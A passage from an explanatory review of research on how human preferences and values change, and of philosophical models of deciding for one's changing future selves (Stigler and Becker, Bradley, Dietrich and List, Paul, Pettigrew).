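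Researchers have two good ways to deal with this artefact. The first is to have some participants rate everything twice and choose only afterwards. Their choice can't have caused any change between the ratings, so any change is the artefact, and researchers can subtract it. The second is to make sure the choice can't reveal people's existing preferences. Tali Sharot and colleagues told people that two holiday destinations would flash up for two thousandths of a second and asked them to choose one, but the screen showed only strings of nonsense letters. People still came to give a higher rating to the destination they thought they had chosen, but not when a computer made the choice.

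The effect shrinks with such corrections but doesn't disappear. Izuma and Murayama combined four corrected studies and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier review. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) analysed 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants. They found an effect of 0.40 and no evidence that a bias towards publishing successes explained it.

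However, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, found no effect in a large online experiment with real money. Participants first chose between a lottery and an alternative that was plainly better or plainly worse, so whether they took the lottery was effectively random. They then chose between the same lottery and a new one, each with some advantages over the other. Those who had taken the lottery the first time chose it almost exactly as often as those who had turned it down. *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* reports another experiment that found no effect, in which participants had to compare the items directly.

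These results are compatible if choosing mainly affects preferences that were vague to begin with. People offered a lottery know its prizes and odds, but the name of a holiday destination gives them little information about the holiday. Also, nobody in the lottery experiment had to give up anything attractive in the first round, which is what is supposed to cause dissonance.

Even where the effect is real, it may not change a person's fundamental preferences. Alós-Ferrer and Granic describe a shopper who isn't sure whether she likes a brand of shampoo, remembers buying it before, and infers that she must like it. Her new preference comes from a belief about herself, which may be false if she bought the shampoo in a hurry. It is also unclear whether the effect lasts. Izuma and Murayama note that when Sharot and colleagues tested people again after three years, they reported no significant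 difference from the control condition.

### Moral judgements over a week or two

A liking for a shampoo is hardly a value, but a view about who should get a scarce kidney comes closer. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, showed members of the public pairs of imaginary patients and asked which of the two should have the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient:

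- the number of children who depended on the patient
- the years of life that a transplant would add
- the years already spent on the waiting list
- the chance that the body would reject the kidney
- the hours of work a week the patient could do afterwards
- past drinking
- past violent crimes
- obesity

People took part in up to five sessions, about two days apart on average. Each session had 60 pairs and took about 22 minutes. The results cover the 404 of 1,410 participants who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

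Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and the facts in a new order so that people wouldn't recognise them. On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven facts favoured one patient and only one favoured the other, and wavered more when the considerations were evenly balanced.

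We can't tell a change of mind from a slip using these rates, because they combine answers from the same session with answers from a week apart. Keswani and colleagues therefore also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session, to estimate how much weight that person gave to each fact. Someone who slips occasionally but weighs the facts as before should produce similar models each time. They compared each person's models from different sessions on 10,000 random pairs and measured how much they agreed beyond chance. Agreement fell slightly as the gap between sessions grew, with a correlation of −0.12.

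The researchers then divided people at the midpoint on each measure. The 147 people with stable answers and stable models relied more and more over time on the fact that mattered most to them, as did the 49 with stable answers but unstable models. The 55 with stable models but unstable answers weighed many facts in every session. The remaining 153 were unstable on both measures. They used the most facts, changed the weights the most, and answered faster than the group of 55.

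A woman who ends up looking mainly at the years of life gained may have worked out what matters to her, or she may be tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which from choices alone and need to learn people's reasons as well.

The argument that the wavering is not just random noise is less convincing. It relies on the wavering going with difficult pairs, complicated weighing and slow answers, but noise would look much the same. If someone finds two patients almost equally deserving, a small lapse of attention can change her answer, while the same lapse makes no difference when one patient is far ahead. Noise also affects the models, because 60 unreliable answers give an unreliable estimate of eight weights even if the real weights never change. This may be why the stability of people's answers and the stability of their models were so closely correlated (0.65).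 The slight fall in agreement over time is better evidence of change, since pure noise should not lower agreement more after eight days than after two.

AI models trained on the answers were also less accurate for people who wavered. Keswani and colleagues trained neural networks on some of each person's choices and tested them on the rest. One type of network had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. GPT-2, a small language model trained on everybody's answers together, made more errors in every group but had a smaller gap, of 5 points. Noise in the answers could explain these gaps, because it can't be predicted. But the researchers also trained networks on a single session and tested them on later ones. For people who were unstable on both measures, errors grew with the number of questions since training,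 in three of the four sessions used for training. Constant noise would not explain that growth.

So a little of the inconsistency in participants' answers probably reflects real change in their moral views, and much of it may be noise. The participants were laypeople judging imaginary patients over a few days, and moral views might change much more over years.

### Abstract values over years

Research over longer periods mostly concerns the most general values. Much of it uses a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who distinguishes ten values, including power, security, conformity, benevolence and self-direction (independence in thought and action). He arranges them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. People rate how important each value is to them, and researchers subtract a person's average rating from each of her ratings, so that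 her scores show how important each value is to her relative to the others.

Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues, in *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions* (2014), asked whether people who enter a new way of life already hold its values or acquire them afterward. They surveyed 39 police trainees in England in their second week and again nine months later, when the trainees had worked with experienced officers and had to make arrests. In the first survey, the trainees already valued power and conformity more, and self-direction less, than other Britons of their age. None of the ten values measured had changed significantly nine months later, though with 39 people the study could have missed a small change.

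Bardi and colleagues followed 131 psychology students and 65 business students from their first year to their third. From the beginning, the psychology students cared more about other people's welfare and less about power than the business students did. Applicants to the two subjects already differed in this way eight to eleven months before their courses started. Two years of study didn't significantly change these values in either group, although the psychology students came to care a little more about excitement and pleasure.

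Migration had a larger effect. The third group were 151 Poles who answered within three months of arriving in Britain, and again 9 and 18 months later. On a six-point scale, their score for self-direction rose from 0.57 to 0.72 and for power from −1.20 to −0.86. Overall, their priorities became more like those of the British. Bardi and colleagues conclude that values adapt when most of a person's life changes at once.

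Their figures are more complicated than that. The migrants arrived valuing self-direction about as much as the British and ended up valuing it more. The researchers had expected power to become less important to the migrants, because it matters less to the British than to Poles. It became more important, which brought the migrants closer to the British only because they had arrived caring about it less than people in either country. The changes also may not last. *The New State That We Are Building* mentions another study of migrants, whose values had returned to their old levels after two years.

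Changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, so researchers also check whether individuals keep their place relative to others. If everybody does, the correlation between their scores in two surveys is 1. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues followed 270 people who were in their twenties at the start. The correlations averaged 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four. Real stability is probably higher, because questionnaires are imprecise. If 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people and the rest is error, two surveys will correlate at only 0.7 even if nobody has changed.

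Among the police trainees, most values had correlations between 0.53 and 0.82, but security's was only 0.12. Police work protects other people's safety but endangers the officers' own, and Bardi and colleagues suggest that security came to matter more to some trainees and less to others. The group was small, so the low correlation could also be due to chance.

Still, adults' values do change. In Vecchione and colleagues' study, achievement became less important on average, while power, concern for others, security, conformity and tradition became more important. *The structure of intraindividual value change* found in four longitudinal studies that when one value becomes more important to a person, compatible values rise slightly and conflicting ones fall, a pattern that random errors in answering a questionnaire would not produce.

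Whether people's values change over a whole life is harder to establish. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* identifies only a handful of studies that follow adults over time, most for three years or less. A single survey of people of different ages is a poor substitute, because older and younger people also grew up in different times. Kanwal and Tran cite the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who argued that people form their core values early and that a society's values change as new generations replace old ones. If he is right, a country's values could change a great deal without many of its citizens changing theirs.

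Some changes with age may also come from changed circumstances rather than changed values. People increasingly put close relationships first as they get older, but someone who expects to live ten more years has less reason to get to know new people than someone who expects to live fifty, even if both want the same things from life.

### How deep the change goes

Momentary wants change, often within hours, but a fixed function that takes account of hunger and timing can describe much of this. People often have no settled preference between particular things until they are asked, and choosing seems to shift vague preferences modestly. Moral judgements waver in close cases, but over a week or so it is hard to find much real change beyond random variation. Abstract values change slowly, and most adults keep roughly the same priorities. None of the studies behind these findings held people's beliefs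 fixed, so they can't prove that a fundamental preference changed. The best reason to think some do change is that drugs, injury and growing up affect the brain without giving people reasons to change their preferences.

The stability of people's abstract values gives only limited support to the view that a fixed function can capture what they value, because ratings of ten abstract values are too general to guide most of their choices. A father might rate benevolence exactly as he did before his daughter was born, but now he would give up a promotion to be with her. His attachment to her is more lasting than a passing want and more specific than benevolence, and a questionnaire about abstract values doesn't measure it.

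## Can a formal model describe values that change?

Even if people's values do change, a single fixed function may still describe them. Suppose a woman loved concerts at 20 and prefers quiet evenings at 60, with these utilities:

| | Concert | Quiet evening |
|---|---|---|
| At 20 | 8 | 3 |
| At 60 | 4 | 7 |

One can read each row as a separate utility function, so that she had one function at 20 and has another at 60. Or one can read the whole table as a single function of her age and her activity, which stayed the same as she got older. Anything else that changes what she wants can be treated the same way. If having children changes her preferences, whether she has children becomes another input to the function.

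The two readings aren't quite equivalent. Separate functions have separate scales, so multiplying the bottom row by ten wouldn't change what she prefers at either age. A single function also compares outcomes across ages, for example by making a concert at 20 worth slightly more than a quiet evening at 60. Someone has to make those comparisons, and adding age to the function doesn't settle whether that should be the woman at 20, the woman at 60 or someone else.

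### Constant tastes and growing skill

The most ambitious defence of fixed utility functions is *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, by the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker (1977). The title is a Latin proverb, "there is no disputing about tastes". People usually use it to say that argument is useless once they find that they like different things. Stigler and Becker thought there was nothing to dispute because tastes, like the Rocky Mountains, do not change and are the same for everyone. In their view, when people's behaviour differs or changes, an economist should look for a difference in prices or incomes.

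One of their hard cases came from the economist Alfred Marshall, who had observed that the more good music a man hears, the more he is likely to want. Stigler and Becker replied that people use purchases, time and skill to produce what they want, such as music appreciation, and get utility from that rather than directly from the things they buy. Their utility function is *U*(*M*, *Z*), where *M* is the amount of music appreciation and *Z* is everything else, and it never changes. Listening builds up "music capital", the skill and experience that make later listening more rewarding. Each unit of appreciation then takes less time to produce, so its "shadow price" falls. Stigler and Becker use this term because nobody buys or sells appreciation in a market.

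Suppose, for example, that utility is *M* + *Z*, where *M* is music appreciation and *Z* is other pleasures, and that an evening at the cinema always yields 2 units of *Z*. A beginner gets only 1 unit of *M* from an evening at a concert, so she gives up 2 units of *Z* for each unit of *M*. An experienced listener gets 4 units of *M* from the same concert, so she gives up only half a unit of *Z* for each. The beginner therefore enjoys the cinema more and the experienced listener enjoys the concert more, although they have the same utility function. A beginner who looks ahead may still choose music. If one concert is enough to train her ear, two concerts give her 1 + 4 = 5 units of utility, while two evenings at the cinema give her 4.

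In Stigler and Becker's account of heroin, by contrast, users want euphoria, and each use makes euphoria harder to produce later. Say a dose yields one unit of euphoria at first and half a unit after some months. A user who cuts back from ten units to eight then needs sixteen doses where she used to need ten. She takes more heroin and gets less euphoria, though her tastes haven't changed. In *Accounting for Tastes*, Becker (1996) extended this approach to habits, advertising and peer pressure by adding a stock of personal capital from past experience and a stock of social capital from other people's influence.

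Reinforcement learning has an even more general version of the defence, the history-based reward of Bowling and colleagues, which needs only the first four axioms. Let *h* be everything that has happened so far, *t* the next step, and *h*·*t* the history with that step added at the end. With a utility function *u* over histories, the reward for the step is

*r*(*t*; *h*) = *u*(*h*·*t*) − *u*(*h*).

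Over a whole life, these rewards add up to the utility of that life minus the utility of the empty history it began with, because every utility in between is added once and subtracted once. An evening at home with a child can give a man a small reward before he becomes a father and a large one afterwards, because his history then includes his daughter's birth. However, Bowling and colleagues warn that an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute such a reward.

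### A function for any behaviour at all

This defence is too permissive because it works for any behaviour. Every behaviour maximises a function *u* that is 1 for the history the behaviour produces and 0 for every other history. For example, a man who walks into a lamp post on his way to work and then goes home maximises the function that assigns 1 to that exact morning and 0 to all others.

A fixed function can still fit his behaviour when chance events, such as the weather, affect what he does. Let *u* be 1 for every history in which he acts at each point as he in fact would, and 0 for the rest. By the formula above, he then gets a reward of 0 for each step he would in fact take and −1 for the first step he would not. But nobody can write this function without already knowing how he would act, so it can't be used to predict what he will do. If he had walked round the lamp post, another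 function would have fitted just as well. A stone rolling downhill also maximises a function of this kind. Finding a fixed function that fits a person's whole life is therefore no evidence that anything in them stayed the same.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns preferences over lotteries, which can violate the axioms, so it is not trivial in this way. For instance, the owner of the driverless taxi violated independence. But an observer sees only the one life a person leads, and very few of the lotteries she might have faced.

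The defence becomes testable when its defender restricts what the utility function can depend on before looking at the behaviour. Stigler and Becker do this by letting listening to music change a person's skill at enjoying it, but not *U*. They predict that if a tax or a police crackdown raises the price of heroin, addicts will cut their use only a little, whereas a similar rise in the price of music will reduce listening a lot. They also predict that a habit will be sensitive to price if it grows because people get better at enjoying something, but not if it grows because they get less out of it. Economists can test this because they can measure price sensitivity separately from the reason the habit grows.

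Restrictions also make it possible for a model to fail. One common restriction is to let utility depend only on outcomes and to explain every change of preference as the result of new information. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Where do preferences come from?*, object that many changes don't look like learning. An agent who learns by Bayes's rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, must already have given some probability to whatever she discovers. She also rules out more possibilities as she learns, which makes it hard to explain someone who switches back and forth between two preferences.

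Their best example is a man fighting an addiction to alcohol, who stays out of a bar because he predicts that the wine inside will tempt him into preferring to drink. A fixed function can describe this choice. If he ranks staying at home first, drinking in the bar second and sitting in the bar without a drink last, he will stay at home, and he would drink if he went in. But with that ranking he has no reason to ask a friend to stop him from ordering, since that could only leave him with his last choice. If he does ask, he must rank abstaining above drinking while he is at home and below it once he is inside.

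A defender could reply that abstaining because a friend insists is a different outcome from abstaining by willpower, and sometimes it is. But with enough such distinctions, the function becomes no better than the one for the man and the lamp post. Strohmaier and Messerli quote the philosopher Richard Bradley, who says that the assumptions needed to keep tastes constant may be as ad hoc as the changes in taste they replace.

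### What stays the same?

A fixed function is most convincing when one can name something that the person has valued all along. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) gives the example of Erik, whose pension scheme offers him an all-expenses-paid trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety if he pays in an extra £50 this month. He would love the trip now but probably won't enjoy it then. Pettigrew agrees that Erik's values need not change between now and then. Erik values bodily pleasure at both ages, but different things give it to him. Similarly, someone who prefers £10 to $10 on Monday and $10 to £10 on Friday may just have noticed that the exchange rate moved.

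Pettigrew calls this the unchanging utility solution, and he denies that it explains every apparent change in values. His example is Aneri, who can train as a police officer or become a conservation officer. She now values conformity slightly more than self-direction, and she expects that police work would make her value conformity much more. (The English police trainees Bardi and colleagues surveyed showed no such change on average, but the example requires only that it could happen.) It is hard to name something Aneri would value throughout, the way Erik values pleasure. The most natural candidate is getting whatever she endorses at the time. One could then construct a fixed function by scoring each moment of her life by how far it gives her what she endorses at that moment, and adding up the scores.

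This function misses something important about Chinara, another of Pettigrew's characters, who is thinking of writing a novel. While she works on it, she will badly want to have written one but won't much care for the writing itself. Once the novel exists, she will no longer care about having written it. She therefore never has what she wants at the time she wants it, and the function assigns no value to her writing the novel. Yet it would be odd to call her irrational, because people care about more than the present moment and she would be working every day towards the thing she values most.

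The function also misdescribes Aneri. If the police job would satisfy her future values even slightly better than conservation would satisfy her present ones, the function ranks the police job higher, however much her values would have to change. That ranking would suit someone who cared only about being satisfied. But a person who would swap her values for any others that were easier to satisfy hardly seems to hold the values she has now.

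A defender could have Chinara score her whole life at each moment, rather than only the moment itself. The novel then adds to her score in every year she spends writing it. Pettigrew does not object to this version, but it gives up the original claim, because her scores for the same life now differ from year to year and only their total stays fixed.

### Revising a ranking

Some theorists accept that a person's preference ranking can change and ask how one change affects the rest. *The kinematics of belief and desire* (Bradley, 2007) models these changes the way Richard Jeffrey modeled changes in belief. Suppose someone glimpses a coat in poor light, and her probability that it is blue rises from 30% to 70%. She still isn't certain of the color, but she can keep her opinions about what would follow if it were blue, such as that it would probably be her brother's, and use them to update her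 other beliefs. Similarly, in Bradley's model, a person makes up her mind about one thing, and the change spreads to her other preferences through attitudes that stay fixed.

Jeffrey's theory measures the desirability of a proposition, roughly how welcome the news would be that it is true, with 0 for no news at all. Imagine a woman who thinks she is equally likely to end up living by the sea or inland. She gives the sea −2 and inland +2. A shipping firm may offer her a job that would mean a 75% chance of living by the sea. Wherever she lives, news of the job would add 1. The desirability of the job is therefore

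0.75 × (−2 + 1) + 0.25 × (2 + 1) = 0.

Now suppose her feelings reverse, so that the sea gets +2 and inland −2. The job becomes attractive, although she never reconsidered the work itself:

0.75 × (2 + 1) + 0.25 × (−2 + 1) = 2.

The general rule, which Bradley calls generalised conditioning, is

*W*(β) = Σ [*V*(β | α) + *W*(α)] × *Q*(α | β).

Here β is the job, and the sum runs over the possibilities α, which are living by the sea and living inland. *V*(β | α) is what the job would have added before the change, given where she lives. *W*(α) is the new desirability of living there, and *Q*(α | β) is the new probability of living there if she gets the job.

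In *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, Bradley (2008) compares this rule with two more restrictive ones. Classical conditioning attributes every change of preference to new information. Jeffrey's version also allows a person's prior beliefs to change. Only generalised conditioning allows her fundamental desires to change too, but it doesn't explain why they change. The woman's new feelings about the sea are an input to the rule, which Bradley regards as a matter of judgement. The rule keeps fixed how much the job adds in each place. This is a strong assumption, since someone who falls in love with the sea may well see a shipping firm differently too.

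Grüne-Yanoff (2013), in *Preference change and conservatism*, calls Bradley's model unrealistic and compares it with Sven Ove Hansson's, which adapts a theory of how people revise their beliefs. Hansson's model, as Strohmaier and Messerli present it, has four operations: adopting a preference, dropping one, gaining an option and losing an option. After each operation, a person should restore consistency with as little change as possible. She has a reason to disturb her ranking no more than she must, because it may have taken effort to reach and her plans may rely on it.

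Suppose someone ranks mountains above cities and cities above beaches, and then comes to prefer beaches to mountains. If she changes nothing else, her preferences will be circular. She can fix this by moving beaches to the top or mountains to the bottom. Either move reverses two of her three comparisons, so counting changes doesn't settle which to choose. Hansson therefore lets the revision specify which options it has "loosened". If a wonderful week on the coast prompted the change, beaches are loosened, so they should move and her preference for mountains over cities should survive.

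Neither Bradley nor Hansson explains why the same event changes one person's preferences and not another's. Strohmaier and Messerli try to fill this gap with a model in which a preference changes if an experience is at least as intense as the person's total commitment to the preferences they would have to give up. In their example, Doyle and Paris are medical students who prefer medicine to physics equally strongly, but Doyle's commitment to this preference is 6 and Paris's is 8. Each sees a patient die, an experience with an intensity of 7 for both. Doyle switches to physics and Paris stays in medicine.

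Commitment in this sense differs from strength of desire, since even a weak preference can be very hard to reverse. Most people only slightly prefer $1,010 to $1,000, but it would take something like a conversion to a religion of poverty to reverse that preference. The model's weak point is measurement. If the only evidence that Paris's commitment exceeds 7 is that she stayed in medicine, the number explains nothing, like the function for the man and the lamp post. Strohmaier and Messerli suggest roughly measuring an experience's intensity by how pleasant or unpleasant it is, but concede that accurate measurements would be very hard to get.

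### When different properties start to matter

Franz Dietrich and Christian List explain changing preferences differently. Every option has many properties, but only some motivate a person at a given time. Her preferences depend on those properties and on a "weighing relation", a ranking of combinations of properties that stays the same throughout her life.

Dietrich and List illustrate this with a man who has to choose between a sweet, unhealthy cake and a healthy one that isn't sweet. His weighing relation ranks sweet and healthy together first, then healthy alone, then sweet alone, then neither.

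| What motivates him | Sweet cake counts as | Healthy cake counts as | He prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweetness | sweet | neither | the sweet cake |
| Sweetness and health | sweet | healthy | the healthy cake |
| Health | neither | healthy | the healthy cake |
| Nothing | neither | neither | neither cake |

A man who cares only about sweetness prefers a sweet cake to a healthy one. If an illness makes him care about health as well, his preference reverses, even though he has learned nothing new about the cakes and always knew which was healthy. In *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change* (2011), Dietrich and List give more serious examples, including a businessman who survives a plane crash and devotes his life to charity.

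The model could easily become as empty as the function for the lamp post, because one can explain any choice by saying that some property suddenly mattered. Dietrich and List show how to prevent this. If at most three properties can motivate someone at once, she can sort options into at most eight levels, because three properties have only eight combinations. The 2011 paper has a stronger result for options that vary along several dimensions, such as the price and sweetness of a wine. With ten dimensions, there are 1,024 sets that might matter to her, and without further assumptions each set could come with an unrelated ranking. Dietrich and List prove that, under two plausible conditions, ten value functions, one for each dimension, determine all of these rankings. The utility of an option is the sum of its values on the dimensions that currently matter.

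Dietrich and List later allowed the properties to include features of the situation, in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (2016), so that the model could describe a polite guest who rejects a slice of cake because it is the largest on the plate. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz notes that the model resembles multi-attribute utility theory, a standard tool for making practical decisions by ranking options according to combinations of their properties.

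The fixed weighing relation limits what the model can describe. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine a student for whom a great professor counts in favour of a course and a lot of mathematics counts against it. Whichever of these properties she attends to, she can never come to prefer a mathematical course to one with a great professor. She could become a keen mathematician only if the weighing relation itself changed. Strohmaier and Messerli know of no principle of rationality that forbids such a change, and they doubt that any psychological law does.

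It is also debatable whether this is a model of changing values. Dietrich and List offer a second interpretation, in which the weighing relation is itself a preference. The man with the cakes then has one fixed ranking of cakes as he perceives them, and the illness changed only what he perceives. The table of concerts and quiet evenings has the same ambiguity. Dietrich and List think that psychology may have to decide between the interpretations, because they differ on what goes on in his mind.

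### Values that nobody had listed

New values are hard to represent in all these models. In Dietrich and List's model, a property can begin to matter only if the modeller has already listed it and the weighing relation already covers it. The dynamic preference logics of Johan van Benthem and Fenrong Liu describe operations that reorder a fixed set of outcomes. Hansson's model does allow new options, and Bradley extended his to people who become aware of something new. In Bradley's extension, people keep their old attitudes only on the assumption that one of the old possibilities is true. Neither model determines how much someone will like an option she has just discovered.

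Another paper called *Preference Change* (Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a woman who has never heard of turmeric and would rather eat fish than soup. One day she has a delicious soup, asks what is in it, and immediately likes turmeric. She now prefers soup with turmeric to any fish. Her general preference for fish over soup no longer holds, so she has to revise her old ranking as well as add a new dish to it. In the paper's model, preferences are rules with exceptions, which she can add or withdraw as she discovers things, without a complete list of possibilities. The model can therefore represent her new preference, but her liking for turmeric still comes from tasting the soup.

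The father who came to put his daughter before his career is in a similar position. Before her birth he could have preferences about having a child, but not about her in particular. A modeller who writes his utility function after her birth can include her by name, but one who wrote it earlier could only use a description, such as "whoever he comes to love most", and the function would give equal weight to anyone else who fit that description.

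## How should an agent choose if it expects its values to change?

A woman who loves concerts at 20 but will prefer quiet evenings at 60 may have to decide at 20 where she will live at 60. Under decision theory, she should choose the option with the highest expected utility, but the theory doesn't specify which utilities to use if hers will change.

### When the change is brief

Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, describes a man at work who would like to spend five minutes on social media at 1 p.m. He knows that once he has logged on he will want to stay for thirty, and that he will regret it afterwards. Suppose his utilities are these:

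| | Five minutes | No visit | Thirty minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after the visit | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| While logged on | 6 | 0 | 10 |

A naive chooser picks the plan that looks best now and assumes he will carry it out. He logs on because he values that plan at 10, but at 1:05 he changes his mind and stays for half an hour, an outcome he values at 0 both before and after.

Strotz (1955) proposed two remedies for such people in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. One is to precommit, which means making sure now that they will later do what they now want. The man could install an app that logs him off after five minutes. If the app lowers his utility by 1, he ends up with 9. If he can't precommit, he should choose the best plan among those he will actually follow, which theorists now call sophisticated choice. He knows that he won't leave after five minutes,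 so he is choosing between 0 and 6, and he stays off the site. The man who stayed out of the bar also made a sophisticated choice, whereas asking his friend for help would have been a precommitment.

The philosopher Edward McClennen argued in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) that one can do better without any app. A resolute chooser adopts the plan that is best by his present preferences and then sticks to it. He logs on, logs off at 1:05 and gets the full 10. But at 1:05 he has to give up something he then values at 10 for something he values at 6. An intention may help him do this, but McClennen needs to show that doing it is rational. Pettigrew objects that the same rule would apply to a plan for a whole life, so someone who made one at 18 could never rationally act on a preference she formed later.

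Resolute choice seems sensible here partly because the desire for thirty minutes is gone by 1:31. The man's earlier and later preferences agree, so the one in between looks like an interruption. When a change lasts for decades, nothing shows that the new preferences are an interruption.

### Lives that one cannot imagine

The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that decision theory fails for some of the most important lasting changes. Someone who tries durian for the first time learns what it tastes like, which she couldn't have learned any other way. Becoming a parent is similar, but it can also change what a person cares about most. Paul thinks that before having a child, she can't imagine life as a parent well enough to give it a utility, and she doesn't know which values she would have as a parent.

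An obvious reply is that she can ask parents. Strohmaier and Messerli explain Pettigrew's version of this reply with an example in which 40% of parents give having children a utility of 2 and 60% give it a utility of 4. A woman who resembles them can use the expected value, 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.2. Paul considers such statistics too coarse to tell the woman how she would find it. Paul also thinks that an authentic choice requires imagining the outcome for oneself. She proposes that the woman ask whether she wants to discover what the new life is like and who she would become in it. Strohmaier and Messerli point out that people can want to discover something without imagining what they will find, so a choice made on this basis would not be authentic by Paul's standard.

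What parenthood feels like may also matter less than Paul assumes. Kevin Reuter and Messerli proposed a model in which a person gives a weight to each consideration. Suppose the wishes of the woman's partner count for 40%, money for 35% and the experience itself for 25%. Her partner wants a child, and money favours neither option, so its weight is split equally. Having a child then scores at least 0.40 + 0.175 = 0.575, and staying childless scores at most 0.175 + 0.25 = 0.425. She doesn't need to know what the experience is like, because even the worst experience would not change the result. Critics reply that people may give the experience a low weight only because it is hard to judge. But Strohmaier and Messerli also report a comparison in which people mispredicted their future happiness just as often for ordinary experiences as for transformative ones, which is evidence that Paul exaggerates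 how special these choices are.

A woman who could perfectly foresee her new values would still need to know whether to choose by those or by her current ones.

### Present values, later approval and second-order wishes

Yoaav Isaacs gives the simplest answer, that an agent should maximise expected utility using her present beliefs and utilities. She can still give weight to her future self's contentment if she cares about it now, but she may also dislike the person she expects to become. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine Luke, who values a life of work and resents that he will one day want to retire and go fishing. He might save less money now so that he can't afford to retire. If only present values count, it is hard to say what is wrong with his doing this.

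The opposite answer, that she should do whatever she will later be glad to have done, is a poor guide, as *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) shows. Pettigrew imagines that a government nudges him into adopting a child, although he prefers to remain childless. He comes to love the child and is glad of the nudge. His approval doesn't justify the nudge, because the nudge gave him the values that lead him to approve. If he had remained childless, he might have been just as glad of that.

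In *Big Decisions* (2006), Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggested using higher-order preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have. Pettigrew illustrates this with Giang, who values seriousness in everything and places no value on frivolity, but wishes he valued it a little. This gives him a reason to spend time with his friend Gail, because he would pick up some of her attitudes. Pettigrew has two objections to making this a general rule. First, higher-order preferences often change along with the others. A woman may approve of her preference for a childless life while she has it, and approve just as much of her new preference once she is a mother. Second, he sees no clear reason why higher-order preferences should take priority when they conflict with other preferences. Someone who enjoys reality television but wishes she enjoyed Virginia Woolf instead could resolve the conflict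 either by learning to love Woolf or by giving up her snobbery about television.

### Values as estimates of the truth

The conflict between present and future values would be easier to resolve if both were attempts to get something right. Ralph Wedgwood defends a view of this kind, on which a person's utilities are her best estimates of how valuable things really are. Pettigrew's character Blandine gave up her dream of playing in a band to study physics. Suppose a musician's life is really worth either 10 or 0. When Blandine was 80% confident that it was worth 10, her utility for it was 8. Now that she is only 10% confident, her utility is 1, although the actual value of that life has not changed.

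On this view, she can treat her future values as she would treat the forecasts of someone who knows more. If she thinks she is equally likely to be 60% or 70% confident of something next year, she should be 65% confident of it today. Pettigrew proves that if all her beliefs fit together in this way, and if facts about value are independent of other facts about the world, it makes no difference whether she evaluates her options with her present opinions or with the average of those she expects to have.

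However, a person should defer to her later opinions only if she expects to have formed them on better evidence. Suppose Aneri is choosing between police work and conservation, and would come to admire conformity only because all her colleagues did. She has no more reason to defer to that opinion than to one she would form when drunk. The view also requires a fact about how any two things compare in value, but Strohmaier and Messerli doubt that there is a fact about whether studying art is more valuable than studying business.

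### Averaging over selves

Pettigrew rejects all these answers, as well as the idea that a single unchanging utility function lies behind every change. He proposes to treat a person as a group of her past, present and future selves. In his view, she should choose by a weighted average of their utilities.

Suppose that conservation work is worth 10 to Aneri now, and would still be worth 10 later because the job wouldn't change her. Police work is worth 4 to her now, and would be worth 11 to the person it would make her. Ignore her past selves, and let *w* be the weight of her present self and 1 − *w* that of her future self. Conservation scores 10 whatever *w* is. Police work scores

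4*w* + 11(1 − *w*) = 11 − 7*w*,

which is more than 10 only if *w* is below 1/7. She should join the police only if her future self counts for more than six times as much as her present self. The threshold depends heavily on how much she stands to gain. In one of Pettigrew's own illustrations, the three utilities are 6, 2 and 18 instead of 10, 4 and 11, and police work wins as soon as the future self has more than a quarter of the weight.

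Her choice therefore depends on how *w* is set. If Aneri counted every year of her life equally, with one present year and forty to come, *w* would be 1/41 and she would join the police. Pettigrew thinks equal weights make it too easy to abandon one's values. A woman in an oppressive society, for example, might give equal weight to a past, a present and a future self. If she campaigns for reform, life improves a little and each self values it at 4. If she learns to approve of the oppression instead, her past and present selves value that life at 2 and her future self values it at 9. The averages are 4 for campaigning and about 4.3 for approving, so under equal weights she should make herself approve. Pettigrew calls some such conclusions monstrous.

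Pettigrew prefers to give a self more weight the more closely it is connected to the present one. He follows the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought that what matters between a person's present and future selves is how much they share, such as memories, beliefs and values. If Aneri's future self as a police officer had very different values, it would count for less in her decision. This also prevents a future self from dominating the decision merely by wanting something intensely, because its weight falls as its utilities move away from the present ones. Pettigrew adds that a person may owe some weight to a past self whose sacrifices now benefit her.

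Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves*, replies that closeness sometimes favours the wrong self. In an example from the book, Fernando can make a binding promise to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to do so now, but expects that in retirement he will want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Closeness favours his present self and hence the charity, which seems right. In Burri's reversed case, Fernanda wants the portraits now and expects to prefer the charity later, so closeness favours the portraits. Burri thinks one could reasonably give more weight to Fernanda's later values because they are morally better.

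Pettigrew's theory can accommodate this because it requires only that the weights add up to 1. That freedom is also its weakness, since suitable weights can make the average recommend either job to Aneri, and most of the hard thinking goes into choosing them. The theory does rule out any option that every one of her selves would score lower than some alternative.

### Can two selves use the same scale?

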